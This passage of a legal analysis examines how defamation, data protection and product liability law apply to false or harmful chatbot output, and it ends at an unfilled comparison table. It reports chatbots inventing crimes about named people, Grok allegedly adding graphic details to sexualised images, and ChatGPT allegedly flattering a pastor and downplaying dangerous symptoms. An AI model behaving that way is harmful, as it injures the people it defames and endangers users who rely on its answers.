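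Claimants in a group action would share the costs, but in England each would still have to prove serious harm to his or her own reputation. Northern Ireland's 2022 defamation statute has no serious harm threshold. If Tweed's clients could sue there, they would avoid the requirement that gives developers their best chance of defeating a claim in England.

Jess Asato, a Labour MP, has brought the claim that has gone furthest in London. She is suing SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, because users made sexualised images of her with Grok, including a video in which someone drugs her before a sexual assault. As Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports, she relies on misuse of private information and on data protection law. She isn't suing for libel, which would suit her badly for the reason the soap-opera actors lost. Viewers who know that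 an image is fake don't come to believe anything false about her.

SpaceXSI uses the same fact against Asato's privacy claim. Its defence of 29 October 2026 argues that the images it left online reveal nothing private because reasonable people would see that they are artificial and implausible. The company also argues that it did not determine what users asked for. Asato replies that it rewrote the requests to add graphic details and published the results from an account it controls. A ruling on who was responsible for the images would be relevant to libel claimants, although the business owner who asked about the accountant did not request a falsehood.

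Asato wants the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. This remedy may matter more to developers than damages. In 2009 Eady doubted that Google could obey an order against displaying "the same or similar words" about the training company. If the High Court decides that a developer can reliably block one person's likeness, developers will find it harder to argue that they cannot block an accusation against one named person.

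Parliament has regulated such images more strictly than false text. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services and online services on which users share content to reduce the risk of illegal content. The Act already covered some chatbots, and in February 2026, after the outcry over Grok, the government announced that it would extend the illegal-content duties to all of them. These duties apply only to content that amounts to a criminal offence. Sexual deepfakes can qualify because English criminal law now covers a "purported intimate image". Brabners' *3 potential ways generative AI could lead to defamation claims* explains that such an image only has to appear to show the person in an intimate state. Libel, however, has not been a crime in England since 2010. The Act therefore does not require a developer to prevent or correct the chatbot's false statement about the accountant, and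 extending the duties to more chatbots would not change that.

Ashley MacIsaac's claim against Google in Ontario came closer to testing the accountant's case. Ontario shares most of England's common law of libel, including strict liability and the defendant's burden of proving truth, but has no serious harm threshold, so the court might have had to decide directly whether Google published its AI summary. MacIsaac sought at least C$1.5 million. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, he argued that Google would owe substantial punitive damages if a human spokesperson had made the accusations, and should not owe less because they came from "software that Google created and controls". He also called the summary's design defective, which would have shifted attention from the words to how Google built the product.

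MacIsaac filed a notice on 29 July 2026 to end the case. Ridder (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that the notice gives no reasons. Google had not won a ruling on the legal question, and nothing suggests that MacIsaac withdrew because his evidence of harm was weak, since a First Nation had cancelled his concert after reading the summary. An Ontario judgment would not have bound an English judge, but it would have been the first detailed answer from a court applying nearly the same law.

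## Brian Hood's complaint against OpenAI: how Australian law would classify the output

Australia inherited English libel law, including strict liability and the defendant's burden of proving truth, but most of its states and territories have recently rewritten the rules for online intermediaries. No Australian court has applied either set of rules to AI-generated text. Brian Hood, a mayor in Victoria, took the first step towards such a ruling when he complained to OpenAI in March 2023, before Walters sued the company in Georgia.

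### Hood's notice

Hood was the whistleblower in a foreign bribery scandal at Securency, a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, and the Victorian Supreme Court commended his courage (Wilding, 2024). In November 2022 he became mayor of Hepburn Shire, north-west of Melbourne. Members of the public then told him that ChatGPT's output listed him among the guilty parties. According to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023), the output falsely stated that he had served time in prison for bribery. True reports about the scandal mentioned Hood close to the word "bribery", so the model had probably learned to associate the two but got his role wrong.

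Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice on 21 March 2023 and gave it 28 days to respond, according to Etheringtons' *Potential defamation lawsuit against ChatGPT*. A claimant must send this formal letter before suing for defamation. Under New South Wales' *Defamation Act 2005 No 77* (2005), which follows the same national model as Victoria's statute, the letter must state where the words can be found, their defamatory meanings and the serious harm they have caused or are likely to cause. The publisher then has 28 days to make an offer of amends, and the claimant normally cannot sue during that time. The offer must include paying the claimant's expenses so far and either a correction or, for online material, a promise to remove or block it. The publisher may add an apology or compensation.

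A publisher does not have to answer a concerns notice, but ignoring one is risky. If it promptly makes a reasonable offer and the claimant turns it down, it has a complete defence. If it unreasonably makes no offer and later loses, the court will normally order it to pay the claimant's legal costs on an indemnity basis, which covers nearly all of them. Apologising is also safer in Australia than in the United States, because Australian claimants cannot use an apology as evidence of fault. In the United States, Google's alleged apology to James Keene helps him show that the company knew about its error.

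The notice procedure suits a newspaper article better than a chatbot's answer. The Act gives a web address as its example of a location, but a private chat has no public address, so the accountant would have to supply a screenshot, the question and the date. If her notice is vague, the developer can ask for details, and if she does not provide reasonable ones within 14 days, the law treats her as never having sent a notice. She can also sue only over the meanings she listed, or ones that are substantially the same. If the chatbot stops accusing her of fraud and starts accusing her of theft, she needs a new notice and another 28 days. In Starbuck's case, by contrast, it is unclear how far a complaint about one accusation counts as notice of others.

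Hood dropped his complaint in February 2024, apparently without filing a claim. According to Wilding, Hood acknowledged that it would be difficult to fight an American company and to prove that enough people had seen the answer to justify substantial damages. The available damages were modest, because Australian law bars punitive damages and caps damages for non-economic loss. The cap was A$421,000 in mid-2020 and has risen somewhat since. The publicity had also helped repair Hood's reputation, and the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT no longer produced the accusation.

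That last fact does not show that the notice worked, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, a week before Hood's lawyers wrote, and the newer model may just have been more accurate about him. ChatGPT later stopped outputting his name at all, which is better evidence that OpenAI had acted.

### Readers' comments and a link to an article

If Hood had sued, the court would first have had to decide whether OpenAI published the sentence. Two decisions of the High Court, Australia's highest court, set the limits of what counts as publication online.

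In *Fairfax Media Publications v Voller* (2021), a majority of the court held that media companies were publishers of the defamatory comments readers had written under stories on the companies' public Facebook pages. According to the explanatory note to the Parliamentary Counsel's Committee's *Model Defamation Amendment (Digital Intermediaries) Provisions 2023* (2023), anyone who is instrumental in communicating defamatory matter, or "contributes to any extent" to it, is a publisher, and the only act required is voluntary participation. The companies met this test by setting up the pages and posting the stories.

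In *Google v Defteros* (2022), by contrast, the High Court held by five to two that Google had not published a newspaper article that its search results linked to. George Defteros, a Melbourne solicitor who had represented well-known figures in the city's gangland wars, was charged in 2004 with conspiracy and incitement to murder. Prosecutors withdrew the charges in 2005. As QLS Proctor recounts, he discovered in 2016 that a Google search for his name brought up an article in *The Age* headed "Underworld loses valued friend at court". He sued Google over the article. Two of the majority judges wrote that the link "merely facilitated access" to it, in a passage quoted in Chambers' *High Court rules Google is not a publisher in defamation case*. The other three stressed that nothing in the search result enticed the user to click.

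A generated sentence is much closer to the comments in *Voller*, and the case for publication is stronger than it was there. The media companies only gave other people a place to write, whereas a developer's own system writes the words and delivers them. The reasoning in *Defteros* depends on a separate article that the user may or may not open. The business owner did not need to open anything, because the accusation against the accountant was in the answer itself.

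*Defteros* also protects search engines less than its outcome suggests. The High Court of Australia noted in its summary of the case that the search result had not reproduced the defamatory material. A search engine can be liable when a result does reproduce such material, as in the South Australian appeal *Google v Duffy* (2017). An AI summary that accuses someone in its own sentences is at least as likely to create liability as an extract that repeats somebody else's accusation.

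A developer could argue that the user prompted the output and that nobody at the company meant to say anything about Hood. Neither argument fits *Voller* well. If any contribution to publication is enough, the user's contribution does not cancel the developer's. The media companies in *Voller* were also held to be publishers of comments they had not chosen or approved.

### Search results under the new rules

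Many Australian publishers and platforms disliked the breadth of *Voller*, and in September 2023 all of the country's attorneys-general except South Australia's approved a set of reforms for "digital intermediaries". The reforms took effect first in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, in July 2024, then in Victoria that September and in Tasmania in June 2025. Queensland and the Northern Territory have also legislated, according to HWL Ebsworth's *Partial Progress*.

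New South Wales' *Defamation Amendment Act 2023 No 36* exempts a search engine provider from defamation liability for search results if its role "was limited to providing an automated process" by which the user generated them. The exemption applies even if the provider knew that a result was defamatory, so the provider need not act on complaints about ordinary results. The exemption does not cover results that someone has paid to promote.

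The protection depends on the definition of a search result, which must be "limited to identifying a webpage" by its title, a link, an extract or an image. An AI Overview does more than identify pages. A summary like the one about Wolf River Electric is not an extract, because none of the cited pages contained its claim. A chatbot that answers from its training falls further outside the definition, since it identifies no webpage and may not search the internet.

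The treatment of autocomplete supports this reading. According to the Parliamentary Counsel's Committee, when a user accepts a suggested search, the exemption covers the results but not "any defamatory meaning in the suggestion itself". If the exemption does not cover two or three words completed by Google's software, it is hard to see how it could cover a paragraph the software composed.

An answer made up entirely of passages copied from web pages, each with its link, is harder to classify. An operator could argue that these are just extracts in a new layout. A court might accept that argument if each passage stood alone, but probably not if the system had added words to join them, as Bing did with "However, Battle".

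According to the explanatory note, Australia was aligning itself with Eady's 2009 decision on Google's snippets. An Australian judge had refused to follow that decision in 2012, so legislators in effect reversed the refusal, but only for simple results like those Eady had considered. A search company can therefore keep displaying a libellous extract about the accountant after she complains, but it risks liability if it puts the same accusation into its own words. This gives the company an odd incentive in Sydney to show the extract and drop the summary for searches on people's names.

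### Who counts as a digital intermediary

Another reform gives digital intermediaries a defence that depends on how they handle complaints. The defendant must have given the claimant an easily accessible way to complain, such as an email address or a web form. If the claimant complained in writing, someone must also have taken, within seven days, whatever reasonable steps were available to remove the material or block access to it. If she never complained, providing that way to complain is enough. She can defeat the defence only by proving that the defendant set up or ran the service out of malice, for example to collect accusations against her.

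The complaint can be much simpler than a concerns notice. It must give the complainant's name, identify the material and where it can be found, and state that the complainant considers it defamatory.

These provisions would benefit an AI developer if it qualifies as a digital intermediary, which the Act defines as a person "other than an author, originator or poster" who provides or administers the online service by which the matter is published. A developer plainly provides an online service. Its best argument is that nobody was the author, originator or poster of the answer, because the model is not a person, no employee wrote the sentence, and the business owner only asked a question. On a literal reading, the answer has no author and the developer is only the provider of the service.

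The argument is clever but will probably fail. The explanatory note gives "originator" a wide meaning that includes "any person who plays a role in creating the content". A company that chose the training data, tuned the model's answers and runs it on its own machines has played a large role. The note also describes intermediaries as subordinate publishers, and a Queensland Parliament committee report on that state's version, *Defamation and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2025* (2025), describes the protection as one for third-party content. Courts are not bound by such documents but do use them to interpret vague words. *AI platform liability for defamation in Australia*, a conference paper presented in February 2026, also concludes that systems which generate text look more like originators than passive conduits.

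An AI search summary has a slightly better claim to the defence than a chatbot answer, because third parties wrote the pages it summarises. But the note's examples of an originator include a person who edits and endorses a statement that someone else drafted, and a system that combines a lawsuit against one company with the name of another has done more than edit.

The defence should apply as usual to a social network when a user posts a chatbot's false answer there. The user is the poster and the network is an intermediary, provided that the network's owner did not also make the chatbot. The defence would not cover Grok's false statement about Campact, because xAI ran the account that posted it.

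Even if a court accepted a developer as an intermediary, the seven-day rule would be hard to apply, because legislators wrote it for posts that stay in one place and can be deleted. The accountant's complaint concerns an answer that one customer received last week, and the next customer's answer will be a new text. The developer could delete the old chat and argue that it had blocked access to the only matter she complained about. It could also argue that no available step would reliably stop the accusation from recurring, in which case the Act would not require it to take one. A strict court would expect a filter on her name and the word "fraud", while a lenient one would let the developer keep the defence even if its model kept generating the accusation.

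### Innocent dissemination and reasonable conduct

A developer that is not a digital intermediary could try the older defence of innocent dissemination, which the reforms left in place. It protects a "subordinate distributor" that neither knew nor ought reasonably to have known that the matter was defamatory, as long as its ignorance was not negligent. DCC's *Google loses landmark defamation appeal* explains that in *Duffy* the defence protected Google until Google received notice and for a reasonable time afterwards, but the company took 16 months to remove the material.

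A subordinate distributor must not be the first distributor, author or originator of the matter, and must not have had "any capacity to exercise editorial control" over it before publication. A chatbot's developer seems to fail every part of this test. Nobody distributed the sentence about the accountant before the developer did. Checking every answer may be infeasible, as OpenAI's expert testified in *Walters*, but a developer that can stop its product from printing a name has some capacity to control the content. Every filter a developer adds to prevent libels is therefore also evidence against the defence.

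The drafters of the reforms thought the phrase "ought reasonably to have known" might discourage platforms from looking for unlawful content, so they provided that an intermediary does not lose the new defence by screening what its users post. The provision refers only to content published by "a person using the online service", so it gives no such assurance to a developer that screens its own model's output.

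Statutory qualified privilege may suit generated text better than either of these defences, because a developer can use it without being an intermediary or a mere distributor. The developer must show that the reader had an interest in having information on some subject, that it published the matter while giving the reader that information, and that it acted reasonably in publishing. The business owner choosing an accountant clearly has an interest in whether the accountant is honest. The dispute would therefore be about whether the developer acted reasonably, and a judge or jury may consider how serious the accusation was, whether the text distinguished allegations from proven facts, and what steps the developer took to verify the information.

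A developer that had verified nothing should lose on this point if its system invented a conviction. It would have a respectable argument if the system had searched court records, found a conviction under the accountant's name and reported it with a warning that it might concern a different person. The majority in *Duffy* refused Google this defence, so developers cannot count on it. But the defence gives them a legal reason to check answers before anyone complains, which the intermediary defence does not.

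### Serious harm, small companies and the remaining states

If none of these defences works, the claimant still has to prove serious harm. The rule resembles England's, but in New South Wales judges must decide the issue before trial if a party asks, except in special circumstances. They can also dismiss a claim on the written pleadings alone. *AI platform liability for defamation in Australia* calls the serious harm requirement an "under-examined line of defence" for AI companies, particularly when the user soon discovers the error. Hood was in a stronger position than most claimants because several people had told him about the accusation and it concerned a crime punishable by prison, though he would still have needed those people as witnesses.

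The only organisations that can sue for defamation in Australia are non-profit bodies and companies with fewer than ten employees and no associated companies. Neither of the Munich publishers could have brought its claim there, because one is a subsidiary of the other. Individuals whom the text also defames can still sue, as Wolf River's officers are doing in Minnesota. Developers therefore have much less reason to worry about false statements about Australian companies than about false statements about the people who run them.

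Two states have not fully adopted the reforms. South Australia adopted some of them on 15 December 2025, including a power for courts to order intermediaries to block material, but left out the search exemption and the complaints defence. Its courts will continue to apply *Voller*, *Defteros* and *Duffy*. Western Australia is not on HWL Ebsworth's list of adopters. According to Richard Graham's *The Defence of Contextual Truth in Defamation Law (Western Australia)*, in April 2025 it had not adopted the earlier round of reforms either, which introduced the serious harm threshold.

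An accountant in Perth may therefore have an easier claim than one in Sydney. The Sydney accountant can't get the same advantage by filing in Perth, because when a statement is published in several parts of the country, courts apply the law of the place most closely connected with the harm, and where the claimant lives is one of the factors. The difference between the states is smaller for a chatbot developer than for a platform. If neither the search exemption nor the complaints defence covers the chatbot's output, their absence in Adelaide leaves the developer no worse off than in Melbourne.

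### Australian reactions to the Munich ruling

By early December 2026, no Australian suit over generated text had been reported, nor had any official review of how defamation law applies to it. An incident in 2025 might have led to a suit. A graphic designer at the *Sydney Morning Herald* illustrated a story about Cheryl Grimmer, a three-year-old who disappeared in 1970. A politician had named the alleged murderer in parliament. The newspaper credited the designer for the illustration, and Google's AI summary then identified the designer as the alleged murderer. Google quickly corrected the error, according to UTS. The quick correction alone would not have given Google a defence unless it counted as an intermediary, but it would have reduced the harm and made an offer of amends look more reasonable.

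The Munich injunction prompted several Australian lawyers to consider how a similar case would go in Australia. Jeannie Paterson, a law professor at the University of Melbourne, thought the court's reasoning was "open to an Australian court", according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). She was thinking mainly of consumer law on misleading statements, under which a company cannot escape liability just by adding a disclaimer. She also suggested that the Munich and Berlin rulings could be reconciled, because users in the Berlin trademark case would arguably be expected to click through to the links, whereas the Munich court thought users would treat the links as optional.

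In Information Age's *Court holds Google liable for inaccurate AI Overviews*, Simon Newcomb, a partner at the law firm Clayton Utz, took the view that the rules that mostly protect online platforms when they pass on other people's information would not cover new content such as an AI Overview. He thought an individual in the publishers' position would have a decent defamation claim in Australia. He saw proof as the main obstacle, because a model may give each user a different answer.

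These are informed predictions, untested in court, but they agree with the wording of the statutes. The Australian route to liability would also be simpler than the German one. The Munich court had to decide whether Google had adopted the content as its own before it could treat Google as directly responsible. An Australian court applying *Voller* would need to find only that Google had contributed to communicating it.

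### Seven days or twenty-eight

The complaints defence gives an intermediary a strong reason to correct falsehoods but no comparable reason to prevent them. The intermediary knows what a complaint must contain, has a fixed deadline and is protected from liability if it acts in time. But the accountant cannot complain about answers she has never seen, and until she complains, the defence requires only that the intermediary have a working web form for complaints.

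If courts hold that developers are originators, as seems likely, that bargain is not open to them. A developer is then exposed to liability from the first false answer, so it has more reason to check answers about named people or refuse to give them. After a complaint, it can still limit its costs by making an offer of amends within 28 days, but unlike the intermediary, it must at least pay the claimant's expenses and satisfy a court that the offer was reasonable. The offer settles only the publication complained about, so if the model generates the accusation again the following month, the developer has to make another offer.

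## Claims outside defamation: inaccurate personal data and harmful advice

Defamation law protects only the person or company that a false statement is about. If a chatbot wrongly calls the accountant a fraudster, she may have a claim, but the business owner has none, even after hiring a worse accountant and losing money. A wrong answer about the dose of a medicine or the date of a battle defames nobody. Most false answers are probably of this kind, and defamation law gives developers no reason to prevent them.

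Other laws cover some of the false statements that defamation law does not. Data protection law requires companies to keep information about people accurate, whether or not an error harms anyone's reputation. Product liability, negligence and consumer law can compensate users who act on a false answer.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's question

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT answered that two brothers, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that Holmen, their father, had been sentenced to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder his third son. None of this happened, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons.

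Holmen had no realistic libel claim, because he was the only known reader. He complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. On 20 March 2025 noyb, a non-profit in Vienna that brings data protection cases, filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority.

The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that Norway also applies. It governs companies that process personal data, which is information relating to an identifiable living person. Article 5(1)(d) requires such data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take "every reasonable step" to ensure that data that are inaccurate, given its purposes in processing them, are erased or corrected without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 17 lets them demand erasure in certain cases, such as when the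 company has processed the data unlawfully.

None of these rules requires that someone else read the statement or that it harm a reputation, so they cover errors that libel law does not. Binns and Edwards give an example from Reuben Binns's experience. A clickbait website quoted him, apparently from a language model's output, on whether a robot could replace an actor in the Harry Potter films, and said he was at Cambridge rather than Oxford. The quotation is inaccurate but hardly defamatory. Companies do not get this protection, as the Munich court noted when it held that data protection law did not cover the publishers.

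noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune its model until it produced accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine, which under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It did not ask for compensation, although the GDPR allows claims for distress that a person can prove.

noyb treats the accuracy warning in OpenAI's terms, which helped the company against Walters, as an admission that the model cannot comply with Article 5. One of its lawyers, quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*, said that a "tiny disclaimer" clearly wasn't enough. That seems right, because the duty concerns the data and not what readers believe about them.

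A developer has better arguments based on the wording of the duty itself. It could argue that a general model's purpose is to produce plausible text, and that an invented biography is accurate enough for that purpose. The UK's regulator took the view in 2024 that the accuracy required depends on how people will use a model, which helps the developer of a tool for writing fiction much more than the developer of a chatbot that people consult for facts. The developer could also argue that it has taken every reasonable step. noyb concedes that ChatGPT began searching the web after Holmen asked his question and may now be less likely to repeat the story.

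### Correcting a fact in the weights

A newspaper can correct Holmen's biography by editing one page in its archive, but a language model has no separate entry about him to edit. What it has learned about names, towns and murder trials is spread across billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the same weights help produce answers about everybody else. The murder story probably did not appear in any training document, so OpenAI could not find and delete its source.

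OpenAI could train the model on a correct answer to Holmen's question. This might not correct its answers to the same question in Norwegian or to a request for a list of notorious crimes in Trondheim, and it could disrupt answers about people with similar names. Oddly, it would also require OpenAI to give the model more information about a private man. Erasing the few true pages about Holmen would leave the model with even less information about him and so make further inventions more likely. The more promising correction is to train the model to say that it does not know who he is.

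noyb had already met the difficulty in 2024, when it complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for another person. OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

Whether blocking satisfies the GDPR depends partly on whether the model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that they do not. On that view, the only inaccurate data about Holmen are in the answer, and a filter that reliably stops the answer might be enough. In December that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, decided that nobody can assume the weights contain no personal data and that regulators must examine each model. If the weights do contain data about Holmen, a filter only hides them while the company continues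 to store and use them. He could then argue that OpenAI had neither corrected nor erased anything.

A filter can also miss a misspelled name. Binns and Edwards expect name filters to fail sometimes, and say researchers are still studying whether correction and erasure are technically feasible. They still think the rights to correction and erasure could be more useful than libel law, which focuses on damages and does less to prevent future falsehoods.

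### Dublin, Rome and London

Holmen's complaint was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing, according to noyb's record of the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the regulator in the country of a company's main European establishment leads on cross-border cases, and OpenAI's is in Dublin. noyb tried to keep the case in Norway. It argued that the American company controls the model and that the Dublin office, for which it found 22 employees on LinkedIn, mostly does sales. It also accused the Irish regulator of offering companies "protection by inaction". The attempt seems to have failed, because noyb's record lists the Irish regulator as the lead authority in June 2025.

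The one-stop-shop rule also undid a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator, the Garante, had imposed on OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes it as the first GDPR fine over generative AI. According to Tribunale di Roma's *Sentenza* (2026), the Garante had found that OpenAI failed to report a data breach, identify a legal basis for training its models, inform people properly, check users' ages and run a publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered. Inaccurate output was not among the grounds for the fine.

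The Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and said it had sent Ireland the files on those it considered ongoing. Judge Damiana Colla found no legal basis for this distinction. She added that it would require a court to examine the merits of each violation to work out which regulator was competent. She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) predicts that the Irish regulator will take up the allegations.

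The GDPR therefore exposes developers to very large fines for inaccuracy, but no such fine over a model's output had been reported by early December 2026. A developer may reasonably treat the risk as small until Ireland decides a case like Holmen's.

Britain kept the duty of accuracy and the rights to correction and erasure when it left the EU. The accountant in Leeds could complain to the regulator without paying court fees, or ask a court to order correction and award compensation. She would have six years to sue, rather than the one year allowed for libel, and no statute would require her to prove serious harm to her reputation. *Aven v Orbis* (2020) shows how far such a claim can replace libel. An intelligence consultancy had recorded an allegation that two Russian businessmen once sent illicit cash to Vladimir Putin. The High Court found the allegation inaccurate and the consultancy's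 checks inadequate, and awarded the men £18,000 each. An award of that size would not worry a large developer, but an order to correct its model might.

Australia's Privacy Act also requires many companies to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate. The United States has no general federal equivalent, but California residents can ask businesses to correct inaccurate information about them.

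### A pastor's lawsuit over medical advice

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 21 July 2026 as a user of the chatbot, not as the subject of a false accusation. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026) gives his account, which OpenAI has not yet had to answer in court.

Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, after two years of seeing doctors about digestive and pelvic problems. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, the answer included advice to see a healthcare provider. Such advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer and more personal. He uploaded X-rays and laboratory results to the chatbot, which returned a diagnosis of dysautonomia, a disorder of the nervous system, and a recovery plan. When he described dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure in the summer of 2025, the reply was that he should stay in his recliner and that the condition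 would be serious only after eight to ten more episodes.

On 13 July he mentioned tenderness in his groin and was told it was "not something dangerous". Hours later, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. According to the complaint, his doctors thought immobility was the likely cause.

The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes the suit as reportedly the first over medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as medical advice, because the family of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, had already sued OpenAI in May over ChatGPT's answers about combining drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

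American courts have long been reluctant to hold publishers liable for dangerous information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. But the court suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might count as a product.

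Winters's lawyers mostly avoid this precedent by attacking how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. They call it defective because it flattered him, remembered his history, imitated a confidant and never cut off the conversation, although OpenAI could already block requests for copyrighted lyrics automatically. If this theory succeeds, it will make developers liable for features that make a falsehood persuasive, and only indirectly for the falsehood itself. OpenAI is also in a weaker position than the mushroom book's publisher, because the publisher had printed somebody else's text.

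The warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes will matter less than it did in *Walters*, because Winters acted on the answers. He argues that the warning was too small and too general to alert him to dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responded publicly that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care (quoted in MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*). OpenAI can also point out that his family urged him to get help.

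Each side can cite research. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes an Oxford trial with more than 1,200 participants. Chatbots identified the condition in 94% of cases when researchers supplied all the details, but people who consulted them chose the right course of action less than half the time, partly because they left out symptoms. OpenAI could blame users for such omissions, though less easily in the case of Winters, who had supplied his records. The complaint cites a Mount Sinai study that tested the newer ChatGPT Health on 60 cases written by clinicians, varied to produce 960 responses. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of the emergencies. Although the study tested a different product, its results make a design problem more plausible.

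The complaint also alleges that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence. If a court agrees that the relevant statute applies to a chatbot's developer, California law would presume negligence and OpenAI would have to prove that it took due care. Another statute the complaint relies on bars AI systems from implying that they hold a medical licence. According to the complaint, that statute took effect around 1 January 2026, nearly six months after the embolism, so it is hard to see how a breach of it could have caused his injury.

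Winters seeks damages, along with orders requiring hard-coded refusals of all requests for diagnosis or treatment and a pause of ChatGPT Health pending audits. Those orders would block good advice as well as bad. The court has joined his case to the other ChatGPT product liability suits in San Francisco, and no ruling on his claims had been reported by early December.

### The same illness in Munich or Leeds

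The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon give a patient in Munich a new way to claim compensation. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault and expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a date that Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* attributes to a recent correction of the text. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Developers replace and retrain their models so often that the new rules should soon cover most chatbots, although they would not have covered the 2025 version of GPT-4o.

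The Directive compensates only certain kinds of damage. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. This covers an embolism, but not the damage to the accountant's reputation or the money the business owner lost. Holmen's distress would be covered only if it amounted to a medical condition.

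The patient would still have to show that the product was defective, and the developer has a serious argument that it was not. The Directive's preamble states that information is not a product, so the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion under the old law in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper's health column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

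A developer would compare its chatbot's answer to the newspaper column. The patient would reply that a newspaper merely carries advice, whereas the software's function is to produce answers, so software that produces dangerous ones is unsafe. The patient's argument looks stronger when it concerns behaviour across many conversations, such as warnings that fade as a chat gets longer, than when it concerns one wrong sentence. No court has decided the point.

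If the answer does count as a defect in the software, the Directive helps the patient prove it. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect, or the causal link between the defect and the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A developer can generally escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defence would be unlikely to work for hallucinations, which developers already warn users about. Developers also cannot exclude their liability in their terms of use.

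In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims under national law that depend on fault. Courts could have ordered developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a developer's fault had caused its system's output. This might have helped people with losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, although they would still have had to establish the fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still governs those losses, while the Product Liability Directive leaves member states little room to set stricter or milder rules for the claims it covers.

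In England the patient would probably have to prove negligence, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes liability without fault only for defective "goods", which probably don't include software supplied online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began a review of the Act in 2025, partly because of software and AI. But Northern Ireland must implement the EU Directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, so patients there may soon be able to claim without proving fault when patients in England cannot.

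English law does not let a business exclude liability for personal injury caused by its negligence. A warning could still help a developer show that it took care or that the patient should have seen a doctor. A warning gives the developer more protection when the loss is purely financial. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's favourable reference for a customer. The House of Lords accepted that a speaker can be liable for a careless statement if they have assumed responsibility for it, but the agency's claim failed because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". The business owner who relied on a chatbot's answer about the accountant would face the same objection.

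### Misleading conduct in Australia

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law could help the business owner more. It forbids misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce, and a company can break it without intending to mislead anyone or being careless. Anyone who loses money because of the conduct can claim compensation, even if they weren't the one misled. A business with ten or more employees, which Australian law normally bars from suing for defamation, could therefore sue for lost profits if a false AI summary drove its customers away.

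A general disclaimer is a weak defence, as Jeannie Paterson suggested when discussing the Munich ruling, because the court considers the impression given by the conduct as a whole. Google won *Google v ACCC* (2013), but there the High Court held that it had not adopted as its own the misleading advertisements that other businesses had written. A developer could not easily make that argument about a sentence its own model composed.

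The developer's best defence may be section 19, which exempts "information providers" for much of what they publish in the course of a business of providing information. Parliament wanted to protect newspapers and broadcasters from suits under consumer law over their reporting, but the definition is not limited to them, and a company that sells answers to questions fits it fairly well. It is uncertain whether a court would extend a protection meant for journalism to a chatbot. If it did, section 18 would be much less useful against hallucinations.

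The pastor would gain little from section 18 even without that exemption, because another statute generally bars compensation for personal injury in claims based on misleading conduct. He would have to prove negligence or rely on Australia's rules on defective goods, which require no fault. Those rules treat software as goods, but a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers may count as a service.

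### Errors that cost the developer nothing

| Falsehood | United States | England | EU | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
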